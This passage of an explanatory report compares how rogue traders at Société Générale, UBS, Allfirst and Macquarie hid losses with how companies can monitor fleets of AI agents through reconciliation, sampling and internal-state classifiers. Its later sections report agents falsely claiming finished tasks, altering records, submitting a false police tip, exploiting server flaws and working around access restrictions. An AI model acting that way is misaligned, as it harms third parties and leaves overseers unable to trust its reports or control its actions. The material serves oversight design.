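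Adoboli recorded real trades late as well as inventing false ones. His futures trades with outside firms reached UBS's settlement system, but he delayed entering them in the system that measured the desk's risk and profit, so its figures omitted them until he did.

UBS had reports designed to list late, cancelled and changed trades, but they did not reach the desk's new supervisor. When the desk moved to a new division in April 2011, the report on its fund trades kept going to the previous supervisor. The report on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders.

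In August, Adoboli also asked the staff who checked the desk's results to leave out or adjust a total of $1.6 billion of profits and losses, citing booking errors and delays. According to the FSA, the junior employee responsible did not challenge the requests adequately or report them to a superior.

### Prices that the traders influenced

Even with a complete list of real trades, a bank will miscalculate its risk if the trader can change the prices used to value them. John Rusnak did this at Allfirst, an American bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. He hid $691 million of losses on currency trades over about five years. Allfirst's back office should have obtained exchange rates from an independent source, but it used rates that passed through Rusnak's computer, where he could alter them. He also recorded false options that appeared to offset his real positions. The bank's reports showed modest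 risk, and a separate feed of market rates would have revealed the error. The scheme ended in February 2002, after staff tried to confirm some of the options with the banks that had supposedly agreed to them.

Four currency-options traders at National Australia Bank lost 360 million Australian dollars, and the loss was discovered in January 2004. They entered false trades and recorded some real ones at the wrong rates, so the desk appeared profitable. Comparing the recorded rates with market rates at the time of each trade would have revealed the wrong ones. A less senior colleague on the desk reported them.

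In a more recent case, Travis Klein falsified quotes used to value some of his own positions. He traded contracts linked to freight, iron ore, steel and coal in the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank. The value of some of his positions depended on volatility, a measure of how much prices are likely to move. Macquarie's valuation team was supposed to get volatility quotes from brokers or test them independently, but some members accepted quotes from Klein instead. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over this part of the FSA's work, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Klein that he falsified at least 46 of the 73 quotes he supplied between June 2020 and January 2022. He changed figures, and sometimes changed the date of a quote or deleted months of data.

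The brokers' original quotes would have shown the changes at once. But false prices accounted for only $1.3 million of the $57.8 million total loss. Klein had hidden most of that total with false trades.

### Alerts explained away

All of these schemes left visible signs. Société Générale's final report counts 74 alerts set off by Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and the inspectors could not connect the other 10 to it. The alerts in the bank's interim report add up to 75. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, an article from Risk.net, gives the number as 93, which neither report supports.

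Some alerts should have been hard to explain. In May 2007 staff found a trade due to mature on a Saturday, when markets are closed. That same month, a comparison of the bank's records with those of ClickOptions showed a €242 million difference in earnings, and in June two more differences totalled €1.6 billion. In July staff found a €7 billion trade with a placeholder where the other party's name should have been.

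The inspectors found that staff had rarely broken the bank's procedures. Under those procedures, staff had to resolve any mismatch, and cancelling the trade did so. They did not have to check whether Kerviel's explanation was true or tell a manager about a large amount, so they usually did neither. Kerviel also varied his false trades so that he seldom had to explain himself to the same people, and he used forged emails seven times.

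Even a real breach did not lead anyone to Kerviel's hidden position. On 24 October 2007 the risk department emailed his managers that the desk had exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million. Kerviel had caused the breach by holding €25 million of shares in three companies overnight without an offset. He answered the email himself and confirmed the breach. His managers did not investigate, and a week later his hidden futures position stood at €30 billion.

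In November the bank also received a warning from outside, when the futures exchange Eurex wrote twice to ask about Kerviel's trading. In one question, Eurex cited the purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his direct manager to verify, but the manager did not react to the surprising facts in the letters.

Kerviel's official results were suspicious too. He declared €43 million of earnings for 2007, six times as much as in 2006 and 59% of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of this to a strategy he had started in July, but the inspectors rebuilt it trade by trade and found that it had earned only about €3 million.

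The FSA found that Adoboli's desk at UBS breached its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. Once, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit but reminded the traders that they needed permission to exceed the limit. Another time, Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to hold a position above his limit overnight. The other two breaches led to no specific action. Nobody was disciplined, and the FSA concluded that supervisors had failed to discourage risk-taking.

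The desk's revenue had also risen from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. Its managers had expected some increase because they had raised the desk's limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits, and none of them asked how the desk was making the money.

Staff in UBS's operations division saw their job as helping traders clear mismatches, and some hoped to become traders. They knew Adoboli's desk produced a lot of mismatches, so another one did not seem worth reporting. In August, a mismatch of 209 million Swiss francs stayed open long enough to reach senior staff and then a risk committee, which decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on 31 August, two weeks before UBS discovered the losses.

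### The same methods at Macquarie

Klein's false trades show that these methods still worked more than a decade after the losses at Société Générale and UBS. In June 2020 a supervisor told Klein, whose freight trades were losing money, to reduce his risk and stop taking on more for two weeks. Klein accepted that he could have done this within weeks, but not days. He told the regulator that he felt unable to disappoint his supervisors, so he entered false trades that made the risk appear lower. He kept entering them to hide his losses, recording 426 over 20 months.

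At first Klein left each false trade open for a few days and then cancelled it. The trades had no match in the exchange's records, so they appeared in Macquarie's daily reconciliation. In July 2020 staff discussed several of them with a supervisor but did not follow up. Klein then began giving his false trades future clearing dates, because the reconciliation left such trades out. A member of the operations staff had mentioned this to him in June as a way of avoiding mismatches. Each time a date approached, he postponed it.

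All those changes should have stood out in a weekly report of cancelled, amended and backdated trades. Between June 2020 and December 2021, Klein accounted for 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 changes, or 70%, including those to his genuine trades. But according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Macquarie, the report excluded futures that cleared through an exchange until May 2021. After that, the software listed them but marked them as already explained, because the bank assumed that the daily reconciliation covered them. Trades with future clearing dates therefore escaped both checks.

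On 3 June 2020, shortly before the first false trade, Klein asked the team that checked daily profits how large a discrepancy had to be before it was questioned, and learned that the threshold was $50,000. He used offsetting false trades to keep his desk's discrepancies below that amount. When he could not, he offered a short explanation in a private chat. In November 2021 he cancelled and replaced false trades, which changed past results by more than $50 million. He told the team that he had "screwed up the close out date", and it did not ask for more detail.

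A routine report finally exposed Klein by showing that he had breached a risk limit when he closed and reopened one of his false trades on 23 February 2022. He confessed at a meeting the next day and resigned. Closing out his real positions cost Macquarie about $57.8 million, and the FCA fined the bank £13 million.

Macquarie knew of several of these weaknesses before Klein entered his first false trade. By January 2020, two outside reviews had criticised its controls on unauthorised trading, and in February its internal auditors found similar gaps. The bank set up a project to fix them but gave it too few dedicated staff and no clear plan. The FCA thinks the fixes would probably have exposed Klein much earlier.

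### What the cases have in common

In every case with a detailed record, the bank received a warning well before it found the scheme. The table draws on inquiries and press reports to give the earliest warning at each bank that someone could have traced to the scheme.

| Bank | Early warning | Scheme ended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Large requests for money, June 1994 | February 1995 | 8 months |
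| Société Générale | Back office rejected seven false share trades, June 2006 | January 2008 | 19 months |
| UBS | False trade with no other side, July 2011 | September 2011 | 2 months |
| Macquarie | False trades missing from the exchange's records, July 2020 | February 2022 | 19 months |

UBS's investigators concentrated on the last three and a half months of the scheme, so they may have missed earlier warnings. The delays mattered because the largest losses came late. Barings made three-quarters of its losses in the final month, and Société Générale still had a profit on Kerviel's trades three weeks before it closed his positions.

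The banks usually asked traders to explain the evidence against them. Schemes tended to end when someone checked with a source the trader did not control. Société Générale's staff called the supposed counterparty, and Allfirst's tried to confirm the options. Macquarie is a partial exception, because the false records themselves set off the alarm and Klein then confessed.

Several of the traders also knew the checks unusually well or had unusual access to them. Leeson ran his own back office, Rusnak's computer supplied the exchange rates, and Klein asked for the threshold. Société Générale's inspectors listed Kerviel's promotion from a control job to a trading job among the warning signs.

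There is less evidence that the traders set out to steal. The inspectors at Société Générale found no sign that Kerviel had taken money from the bank, although higher official earnings could have raised his bonus. His bonus for 2006 was €60,000, and for 2007 he asked for €600,000 and got €300,000. Klein began by trying to appear obedient, and a bank that looked only for missing money would not have found either trader.

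### The schemes that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from traders who got caught, and they may not be typical. Suppose 100 traders each hide a loss. Ninety win the money back within a few months and delete their false entries, while the other ten keep losing until their banks find out. The public record would contain only the ten disasters, so readers would underestimate how often traders hide losses and overestimate how often doing so ends badly.

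Kerviel's case suggests how a trader could hide a breach, recover the losses and never be caught. According to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, he was more than €2.5 billion down at one point in 2007, but by the end of December he had recovered the money, made €1.5 billion more and closed his index positions. A profit that large would have been hard to hide for long, but a trader who had lost and recovered €2 million could have stopped there. Investigators found Adoboli's first years of concealment only because his $2.3 billion loss led them to look back.

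After discovering Kerviel's fraud, Société Générale examined 315 other people whose trades or behaviour matched the warning signs in his case. Through interviews and checks of their trades, the inspectors established that none had used his methods. But they searched only for those methods and signs, so they could have missed a trader who hid losses in another way.

The UBS case gives a reason to distrust a clean review of controls. Kerviel's fraud prompted UBS to review its defences against rogue traders in July 2008. It found some weaknesses, but no evidence of any that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period. Adoboli's concealment began five months later. The reviewers had suggested a closer look at controls in the exchange-traded funds business, where he worked, but by December 2010 UBS had decided this was unnecessary because a recent internal audit had covered the desk.

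The selection problem also makes warning signs look more reliable in hindsight than they are. Kerviel took few holidays, earned far more than the year before and entered many trades with delayed start dates. But 315 of his colleagues shared enough of these signs to need checking, and the inspectors cleared them all of using his methods. A combination of signs might be much stronger evidence than any single sign, but the inspectors did not publish how many of the 315 showed several at once. They also did not count how many alerts an ordinary trader set off in a year, so their report does not show how unusual Kerviel's 74 were.

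## Checking agents' records against independent evidence

Traders' schemes at banks usually ended when someone checked a source that the trader did not control. The owner of a fleet of agents can check such sources every day, because payment systems, mail servers, code repositories and cloud providers all keep their own records of what agents did. Comparing those records with the ledger, a form of reconciliation, can reveal entries that don't match what happened and actions that have no entry.

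An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it has done. Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026) quotes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other institutions, in which agents several times reported completing a task "while the underlying system state contradicted those reports".

These reports need not be deliberate lies. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript in simulated deployments. Rein therefore advises developers who want protection against a hostile agent to treat everything it writes as untrusted, and to treat the systems that record its actions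 as critical to security and guard them accordingly.

### Matching the ledger to receipts

For each kind of action, the company needs a record that the agent cannot edit.

| Action | Independent record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank or card statement | Whether the goods arrived |
| Order | Confirmation that the supplier sends to a separate mailbox | Orders the supplier ignored |
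| Email | Mail server's log | Whether the message was true |
| Code change | Repository's history | What the code does when it runs |
| New cloud server | Provider's audit log and bill | What agents do on the server |

If the payment tool puts the ledger's reservation number in the payment reference, software can match entries exactly instead of guessing from dates and amounts. Here is an invented day for the purchasing agents:

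| Reservation | Payment in the ledger | Payment on the bank statement | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Whether the order is really refundable |
| 102 | $5,000 | None | Whether the payment is late, failed or never existed |
| 103 | Cancelled | $8,000 | Whether the supplier received the cancellation |
| None | None | $9,000 | Who paid, and with which login |

The ledger shows $25,000 of payments and the bank statement shows $37,000. The totals differ by only $12,000, but $22,000 of payments don't match, because the $5,000 missing from the bank statement partly offsets the $17,000 missing from the ledger. The software should therefore compare individual entries. It should check each ledger entry against the bank statement to find invented entries, like Kerviel's at Société Générale, and each payment on the bank statement against the ledger to find real payments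 that were never recorded. Barings could have found Leeson's losses with the second check.

Reservation 101 matches, but its charge may still be wrong. The ledger charged it $1,000, on the assumption that the company could return the machine. If the sale was final, the charge should have been $14,000. A bank statement doesn't show whether a sale was final, so the software also has to compare the charge with the supplier's terms. Mohammadi's tests showed that a wrong label can badly undermine the budget, so this comparison deserves as much attention as checking the payment.

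Two practices at the banks would defeat this check. Société Générale's staff closed a mismatch when the trader cancelled the trade, and Macquarie's daily reconciliation left out trades with future clearing dates. A fleet's owner should close a mismatch only on outside evidence, never on the agent's explanation. The owner should also keep a list of everything the reconciliation excludes and name another check that covers each item.

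For payments, agents are easier to check than traders were. Software can compare every entry with its receipt every few minutes, while Kerviel's bank checked some of his false trades once a month. But a card payment may take days to settle, so the software should track how long each entry has waited for its receipt.

### Actions that nobody confirms

A supplier who wants to be paid will send an invoice, but nobody has a similar reason to report most of an agent's other actions. The comparison with banks is weakest for those actions.

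Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers several such actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police's tip form, writing that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

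Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's files after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied even if they had believed the tip. A bank's counterparty sends a confirmation without being asked, but here the only independent record was held by an organisation that did not know an AI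 company was involved.

In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and attributes most of them to "persistence", a tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the described cases in tests. These tests were easy to pass because Anthropic already knew what to look for. Société Générale's search for other traders who used Kerviel's methods had the same limitation.

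When no outsider will confirm an action, the company can record the agent's request as it leaves the company's network, in a log that agents cannot edit. The log would include every form an agent submits, but it helps only if someone reads it or has software search it. Software with its own login can also inspect the result. If an agent reports that it backed up a table before deleting it, the software can find the backup and try to restore it. This evidence is independent of the agent but still relies on the company's own systems, so it is weaker than a bank statement. The company could reasonably deduct more from the risk budget for actions that it cannot check afterwards.

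### Accounts missing from the ledger

Reconciliation covers only the accounts that someone has listed, and the list that Barings' head office used did not include Leeson's account 88888.

Anthropic had a similar gap in its records in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which it believed were all those in which Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it found a set it had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

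It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A quick first pass over every transcript, followed by a closer review of those flagged, is a good model for a fleet's owner, who also cannot read everything. But because Claude reviewed Claude's transcripts, the reviewer could have missed the same problems as the agent.

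A company should therefore build its list of accounts from outside sources instead of asking its agents or their developers. It can ask its banks, cloud providers and main suppliers for every account in its name, and list every login and access key that its systems have issued. It should add to the ledger, or disable, any of these that can spend money or cause harm without a reservation. The company should also test the routes it believes are closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that its models had used various configuration mistakes in its sandboxes, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

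The Barings comparison holds for accounts that cost money, because a bill eventually arrives, as the exchange's margin calls did. It doesn't apply to free accounts or to someone else's credentials. In one case in Anthropic's October report, a model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. No invoice would have reached Anthropic, so only a record of the agent's outgoing requests could have revealed the query. Agents can also open accounts much faster than a trader can, so an annual search is too infrequent.

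### Gross totals and cancelled entries

Kerviel's false trades hid the risk of his real ones because the bank netted them against each other. Agents' harmful actions rarely offset each other, but refunds, returns and cancellations can reduce an agent's recorded exposure. Suppose an agent has placed $200,000 of orders and recorded cancellations for $190,000 of them, so its net exposure appears to be $10,000. If the suppliers never received the cancellations, the company still owes $200,000.

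The owner can prevent this by letting a cancellation free up budget only when the supplier confirms it. A daily report should still show orders and cancellations separately, a check Société Générale lacked. A large gross figure with a small net one is worth asking about even when every entry has a receipt.

It also did not review cancelled and changed trades. A fleet's ledger should never overwrite an entry. Each correction should be a new entry that points to the old one and records who requested the change and on what evidence. Reviewers can then look for entries that were cancelled shortly before a check or whose dates changed repeatedly. Both patterns were common in the false trades at Société Générale and Macquarie.

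Counting cancellations is less useful for checking agents than it would have been at Macquarie, where Klein made most of his desk's changes. Software often reserves more money than an action uses, as Khan's did, so the ledger is constantly releasing the excess. The review has to separate these routine releases from cancellations of whole orders.

Comparing an agent with other agents may not work either. Klein stood out because the other traders behaved differently, but if fifty purchasing agents run on the same model and all cancel orders for the same bad reason, none of them will stand out. The company should also compare each agent with its own past behaviour and with agents that run on a different model.

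### Success that nobody can explain

Kerviel's and Adoboli's managers saw earnings jump and did not find out where the money came from. The equivalent warning sign with agents is a completed task that should have been impossible, or a saving that market prices cannot explain.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian whose AI assistant found a security flaw and used it to book fitness classes months further ahead than the booking system normally allowed. The assistant would have scored very well on a measure that counted only completed bookings.

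Recalculating a surprising result is the way to check it, as Société Générale's inspectors did with one of Kerviel's strategies. If a purchasing agent reports that it saved $40,000 on steel, software can calculate the saving from suppliers' published prices. If the software gets $6,000, someone should ask about the other $34,000. There may be a good explanation, such as a bulk discount, and more capable models will often succeed in unexpected ways.

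Agents have no bonus to protect, so a trader's motives do not carry over directly. But developers may train an agent on a score that rewards tasks that look finished, which could encourage it to report success falsely. Kerviel hid most of his profit, but such an agent would have a reason to exaggerate its results. Checking those results is therefore more useful for detecting misconduct than checking a trader's official earnings was.

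### How many entries to review

Software can match every payment, but people have to judge whether an email was truthful or a purchase made sense, and they can read only some of the entries. If they review a random share q of all entries, and k of the entries are false, the chance that the sample contains at least one false entry is about

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Each false entry has a 95% chance of being left out of a 5% sample. If there are 20 false entries, the chance that all of them are left out is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the sample includes at least one about 64% of the time.

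| False entries | 5% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| 60 | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to detect repeated false entries, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 false entries, the company would have to review about 14% of all entries. If there were only one false entry, it would have to review 95%.

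The table's figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every false entry they see. At UBS and Société Générale, staff saw false trades and accepted the traders' explanations. If reviewers recognise only half of the false entries they read, a 5% sample works like a 2.5% sample. The chance of detection falls from 64% to 40% with 20 false entries, and from 95% to 78% with 60.

Detection may also come late. If reviewers read a random 5% of entries, the first false entry they read will be, on average, the twentieth the agents have made. If each false entry costs the company $5,000, it will have lost about $100,000 by the time the agents make that entry, plus any further losses before a reviewer reads it.

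Reviewing every large entry helps catch rare, very large false entries but leaves less time for the rest. Suppose the purchasing company has 1,000 entries a week, 40 of them above $10,000, and enough staff to review 50. A random sample gives a single false $50,000 order a 5% chance of review. If the staff review all 40 large entries, they are certain to see that order, but they can review only 10 of the other 960. The chance of sampling at least one of 20 small false entries then drops from 64% to about 19%. The company should probably accept that lower chance, since one large order can use a fifth of its budget, and rely on software to find patterns among the small entries.

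### Grouping actions across agents

Many monitoring systems count problems by agent and raise an alarm when one agent has too many. Suppose the alarm goes off at five false entries. If 20 agents make three each, the fleet has 60 false entries and no alarm goes off. Lowering the threshold to three would catch these agents but would also flag many that had made a few honest mistakes.

Grouping the entries by something other than the agent solves the problem. If all 60 payments went to the same new supplier, a count by supplier would immediately show 60. It is also useful to group entries by the bank account that received the money, the model version, the website an agent contacted, the document it read before acting, or the agent that started it.

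The same weakness appeared at Société Générale, where alerts about Kerviel went to different teams and nobody put them together. The bank needed to group alerts by trader, but a company running a fleet of agents needs to group them by cause, because the same cause may affect many agents. Société Générale found nobody else who had used Kerviel's methods, but a company that finds a fault in one copy of a model should expect to find it in other copies.

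The four break-ins by Claude show why the cause of an incident matters more than which agent was involved. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which didn't try to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. Yet all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Counting incidents by partner would have revealed this pattern, but counting by agent would have hidden it because each agent had only one.

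*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. That many cases suggest a common cause, although a single upload could have been an odd mistake.

Grouping also creates false alarms. If software watches 200 groups a week and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual by chance, it will raise two false alarms a week on average. Some large groups are legitimate, such as 60 orders from the company's regular steel supplier. The owner needs to record what an ordinary month looks like before setting thresholds.

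### Reading a model's internal signals

All of these checks begin after an agent has acted, and banks want earlier warnings for their own agents. In October, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) described a research system that flags agents about to do something risky. In November, Reuters (2026) reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls* that the banks were acting to stop agents going rogue.

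*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a system from Barclays that reads the numbers representing a model's internal state just before an agent acts. A program called a sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into simpler features, some of which people can interpret, such as one that responds to passwords. Two small classifiers then use the features to estimate whether the agent needs a tool and whether its next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. A company could use these estimates to allow the action, block it or send it to a person.

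Tatsat and Shater tested the system on recorded tasks with two open models.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls tested | 987 | 1,004 |
| High-risk calls | 69 | 89 |
| High-risk calls flagged | 49 (71%) | 61 (69%) |
| Other calls wrongly flagged as high-risk | 20 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy from rating every call low-risk | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The overall accuracy overstates how well the system detects high-risk calls, because nearly nine in ten calls were low-risk. The share of high-risk calls flagged is more informative, and the system missed about three in ten of those calls. False alarms would also be a bigger problem where high-risk calls are rarer. At the GPT-OSS rates, a fleet that made 10,000 calls, ten of them high-risk, would get about seven correct warnings and 218 false ones.

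In this test, "high-risk" referred to the type of action, such as logging in or messaging an outsider, not to whether the action was a mistake. Software outside the agent can usually read the type from the request, as Chen's interface does. The classifier that predicts whether a tool is needed may therefore add more information. It flagged about three-quarters of the cases in which GPT-OSS failed to use a tool that the task required. At the purchasing company, it could catch an agent that approved an invoice without opening it.

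Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that their risk labels come from a rough keyword scheme and that their risk classifier transferred less well to a second set of tasks. A simpler classifier that skipped the autoencoder was more accurate on the original tasks, but its warnings were harder to explain. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues more generally that an internal signal means different things in different settings, so developers must calibrate it to the setting where the agent works. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot read the model's internal state. Companies that can read it can sensibly use it to help choose which entries people review, but receipts remain the evidence of what happened.

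Any monitoring system also needs testing by outsiders. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents.

### A substitute for compulsory leave

Many banks require traders to take two consecutive weeks off each year. A colleague manages the trader's positions during that time, which may expose a fraud that needs daily attention. Klein, for example, had to keep postponing the clearing dates of his false trades.

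The nearest equivalent for a fleet is to stop an agent and give its open work to a replacement, which must use suppliers' and banks' records to account for every outstanding order. If the company did this with a different five of its fifty purchasing agents each week, it would cover them all in ten weeks. Any order the replacement could not trace to an outside record would go to a person.

The equivalence is rough because a trader's colleague thinks differently from the trader, while a fresh copy of the same model may accept the same false record for the same reason. Resetting the agent's memory does not help if the replacement reads the old notes, since a misleading file can pass on an error, as one did in the AI Village experiment. A different model or a person makes a better replacement, and should start without the old agent's files. The company should still save those files and the agent's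 memory before the reset, because they may be the only record of why the agent acted as it did.

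## Responding when a limit is reached

An accurate ledger is of little use if nobody acts when it shows a breach. Regular reports at JPMorgan in 2012 and Credit Suisse in 2020 and 2021 showed that the banks were over their limits. Managers discussed the breaches, raised limits and changed how they measured risk, and each bank lost more than $5 billion.

### JPMorgan's 330 breaches

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders, one of whom the market nicknamed the London Whale, built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Between January and April, the office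 exceeded its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. The traders also valued their positions too favorably, but the breaches still appeared in the bank's ordinary reports.

In mid-January the office went over its VaR limit of $95 million, which pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million while the office finished a new VaR model. When the office began using the model at the end of January, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the traders had not cut their position. The Senate investigators found that employees had pushed for quick approval of the model because it would produce a lower figure.

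The bank's own account, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), describes an error in the model, which staff ran by copying data between spreadsheets. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, the correct answer is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 18%. The faulty formula gives 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or 9%. The error halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The bank returned to its old model in May.

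Other measures still showed the danger. One limit capped how much the portfolio could lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, rose by 0.01 percentage points. The office exceeded it by 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April. The traders said the measure was wrong and proposed a different one. Another model projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". By the end of 2012, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

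### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, and its founder, Bill Hwang, made very large bets on a few shares. He placed many of them through swaps with Credit Suisse, in which the bank paid Archegos when the shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. If Archegos could not pay, the bank would lose whatever Archegos's deposit, or margin, did not cover. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% of the position to 7.5%.

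Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), from a special committee of the bank's board, describes two limits on Archegos. One was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, the bank's loss if Archegos defaulted, estimated at 95% confidence. By August 2020 that estimate was $528 million. The bank's records listed the breach as open for 169 days.

The scenario limit was a $250 million loss in a hypothetical market crash. Archegos exceeded it almost every week from July 2020 until it defaulted in March 2021.

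| Date | What the reports showed | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | $828 million of scenario exposure | Discussed a new margin formula, which they never introduced |
| September 2020 | Nearly twice the limit, even in a milder scenario | Adopted the milder scenario; a new committee set no deadline |
| December 2020 | Still over the limit | Moved the swaps to a subsidiary with a higher tolerance for losses |
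| Early 2021 | Credit rating cut, breaches growing | Raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| March 2021 | $20 billion of positions, four times the next-largest client's | Returned $2.4 billion of spare margin to Archegos |

The original scenario assumed that shares in developed markets fell by 30%, and the milder one assumed 20%. The head of the unit that proposed the change had previously handled sales to Archegos and had never worked in a risk role. The independent risk department agreed to the change.

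The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin from Archegos at three days' notice. In February 2021, risk staff suggested asking for $1 billion, but the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million. Its software team calculated that applying the bank's rules for Archegos's ordinary share portfolio to the swaps would require another $3 billion. The head of the unit had an analyst draft gentler rules, which required $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored that proposal, and the oversight committee decided that the bank would ask for $250 million if Archegos kept ignoring it. Archegos defaulted on 26 March, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

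Staff had some reason to distrust the potential exposure figures. The bank had changed its model in January 2020, and staff had traced some of the large numbers to bad data. The model later underestimated exposure, putting it near zero three weeks before the default. But the scenario figures, which did not depend on that model, also showed that the bank was taking far too much risk.

The Archegos breach was also one of many. In October 2020, the bank's auditors counted 180 open breaches caused by new trading or changes in collateral, with an average age of 47 days, and 824 caused by market movements, with an average age of 100 days. The bank's rules required more senior managers to approve larger scenario breaches, with thresholds at $125 million and $1 billion, but set no deadline for ending a breach. The heads of the investment bank and of group risk did not recall hearing about Archegos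 until two days before it defaulted.

### Settling exceptions in advance

Both banks decided how to handle a breach during the breach itself, when enforcing the limit would have meant cutting a position or upsetting a client. The owner of a fleet of agents can decide before the agents start work who may grant an exception, how long it lasts, which allowance it counts against and who may change the risk measure.

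The Volcker Rule, which US regulators adopted in 2013 and revised in 2019, bars banks from most trading for their own profit. For regulators to presume that a desk's market making complies, the bank must set limits for the desk, record every breach and every temporary or permanent limit increase, and give regulators those records on request. After a breach, it must bring the desk back within its limits "as promptly as possible". Its written procedures must require approval for any trade that exceeds a limit and an independent review of the reasons for any increase.

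A fleet's owner can copy most of this but should replace "as promptly as possible" with a deadline. After Archegos collapsed, Credit Suisse planned to send any potential exposure breach or temporary increase above $10 million to its executive board if staff had not resolved it within five days. A fleet can run up losses much faster, so the purchasing company might allow only 24 hours.

The company could let its agents use $225,000 of the $250,000 budget freely and reserve $15,000 for exceptions and $10,000 for a written list of essential purchases. Each exception would cover one named order and expire after a day if the agent had not placed the order. The ledger would record the charge, the reason and who approved the exception. The approver's own work should not depend on the order going through.

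Because the exceptions come out of the $250,000, they cannot raise the total. If the $15,000 runs out, any further money has to come from elsewhere, such as the $150,000 the company kept for risks unrelated to agents. Whoever is responsible for the payroll should make that decision. The company should also review frequent exceptions, since they may mean that the allowances are too small or that the agents are doing something unexpected. Credit Suisse, for example, repeatedly gave Archegos extra time to bring its portfolio back into balance, once for as long as five months.

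Changing the measure is harder to regulate. A ban on changes during a breach could keep a faulty formula in place, but JPMorgan's case shows the danger of allowing them. The company could instead run both formulas for a month and count whichever gives the higher charge. This would block some good orders if the old formula was too strict, but nobody could end a breach by switching formulas. Staff would also have a month to find a spreadsheet error that halved the new formula's result before it affected the budget.

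Consequences for breaching a limit also matter. UBS disciplined nobody for its breaches in 2011, and Credit Suisse dismissed nine people and imposed about $70 million of penalties only after the loss. A fleet's owner can cut an agent's allowance after a breach and hold whoever approved an exception responsible for it.

### Steps at 70%, 90% and 100%

With these rules in place, the software can restrict orders more tightly as the fleet uses up its budget. The thresholds here are invented. They apply to what the fleet's total would be after an order, including money reserved in the ledger but not yet spent.

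| Budget used | Continues | Waits for a person | Stops |
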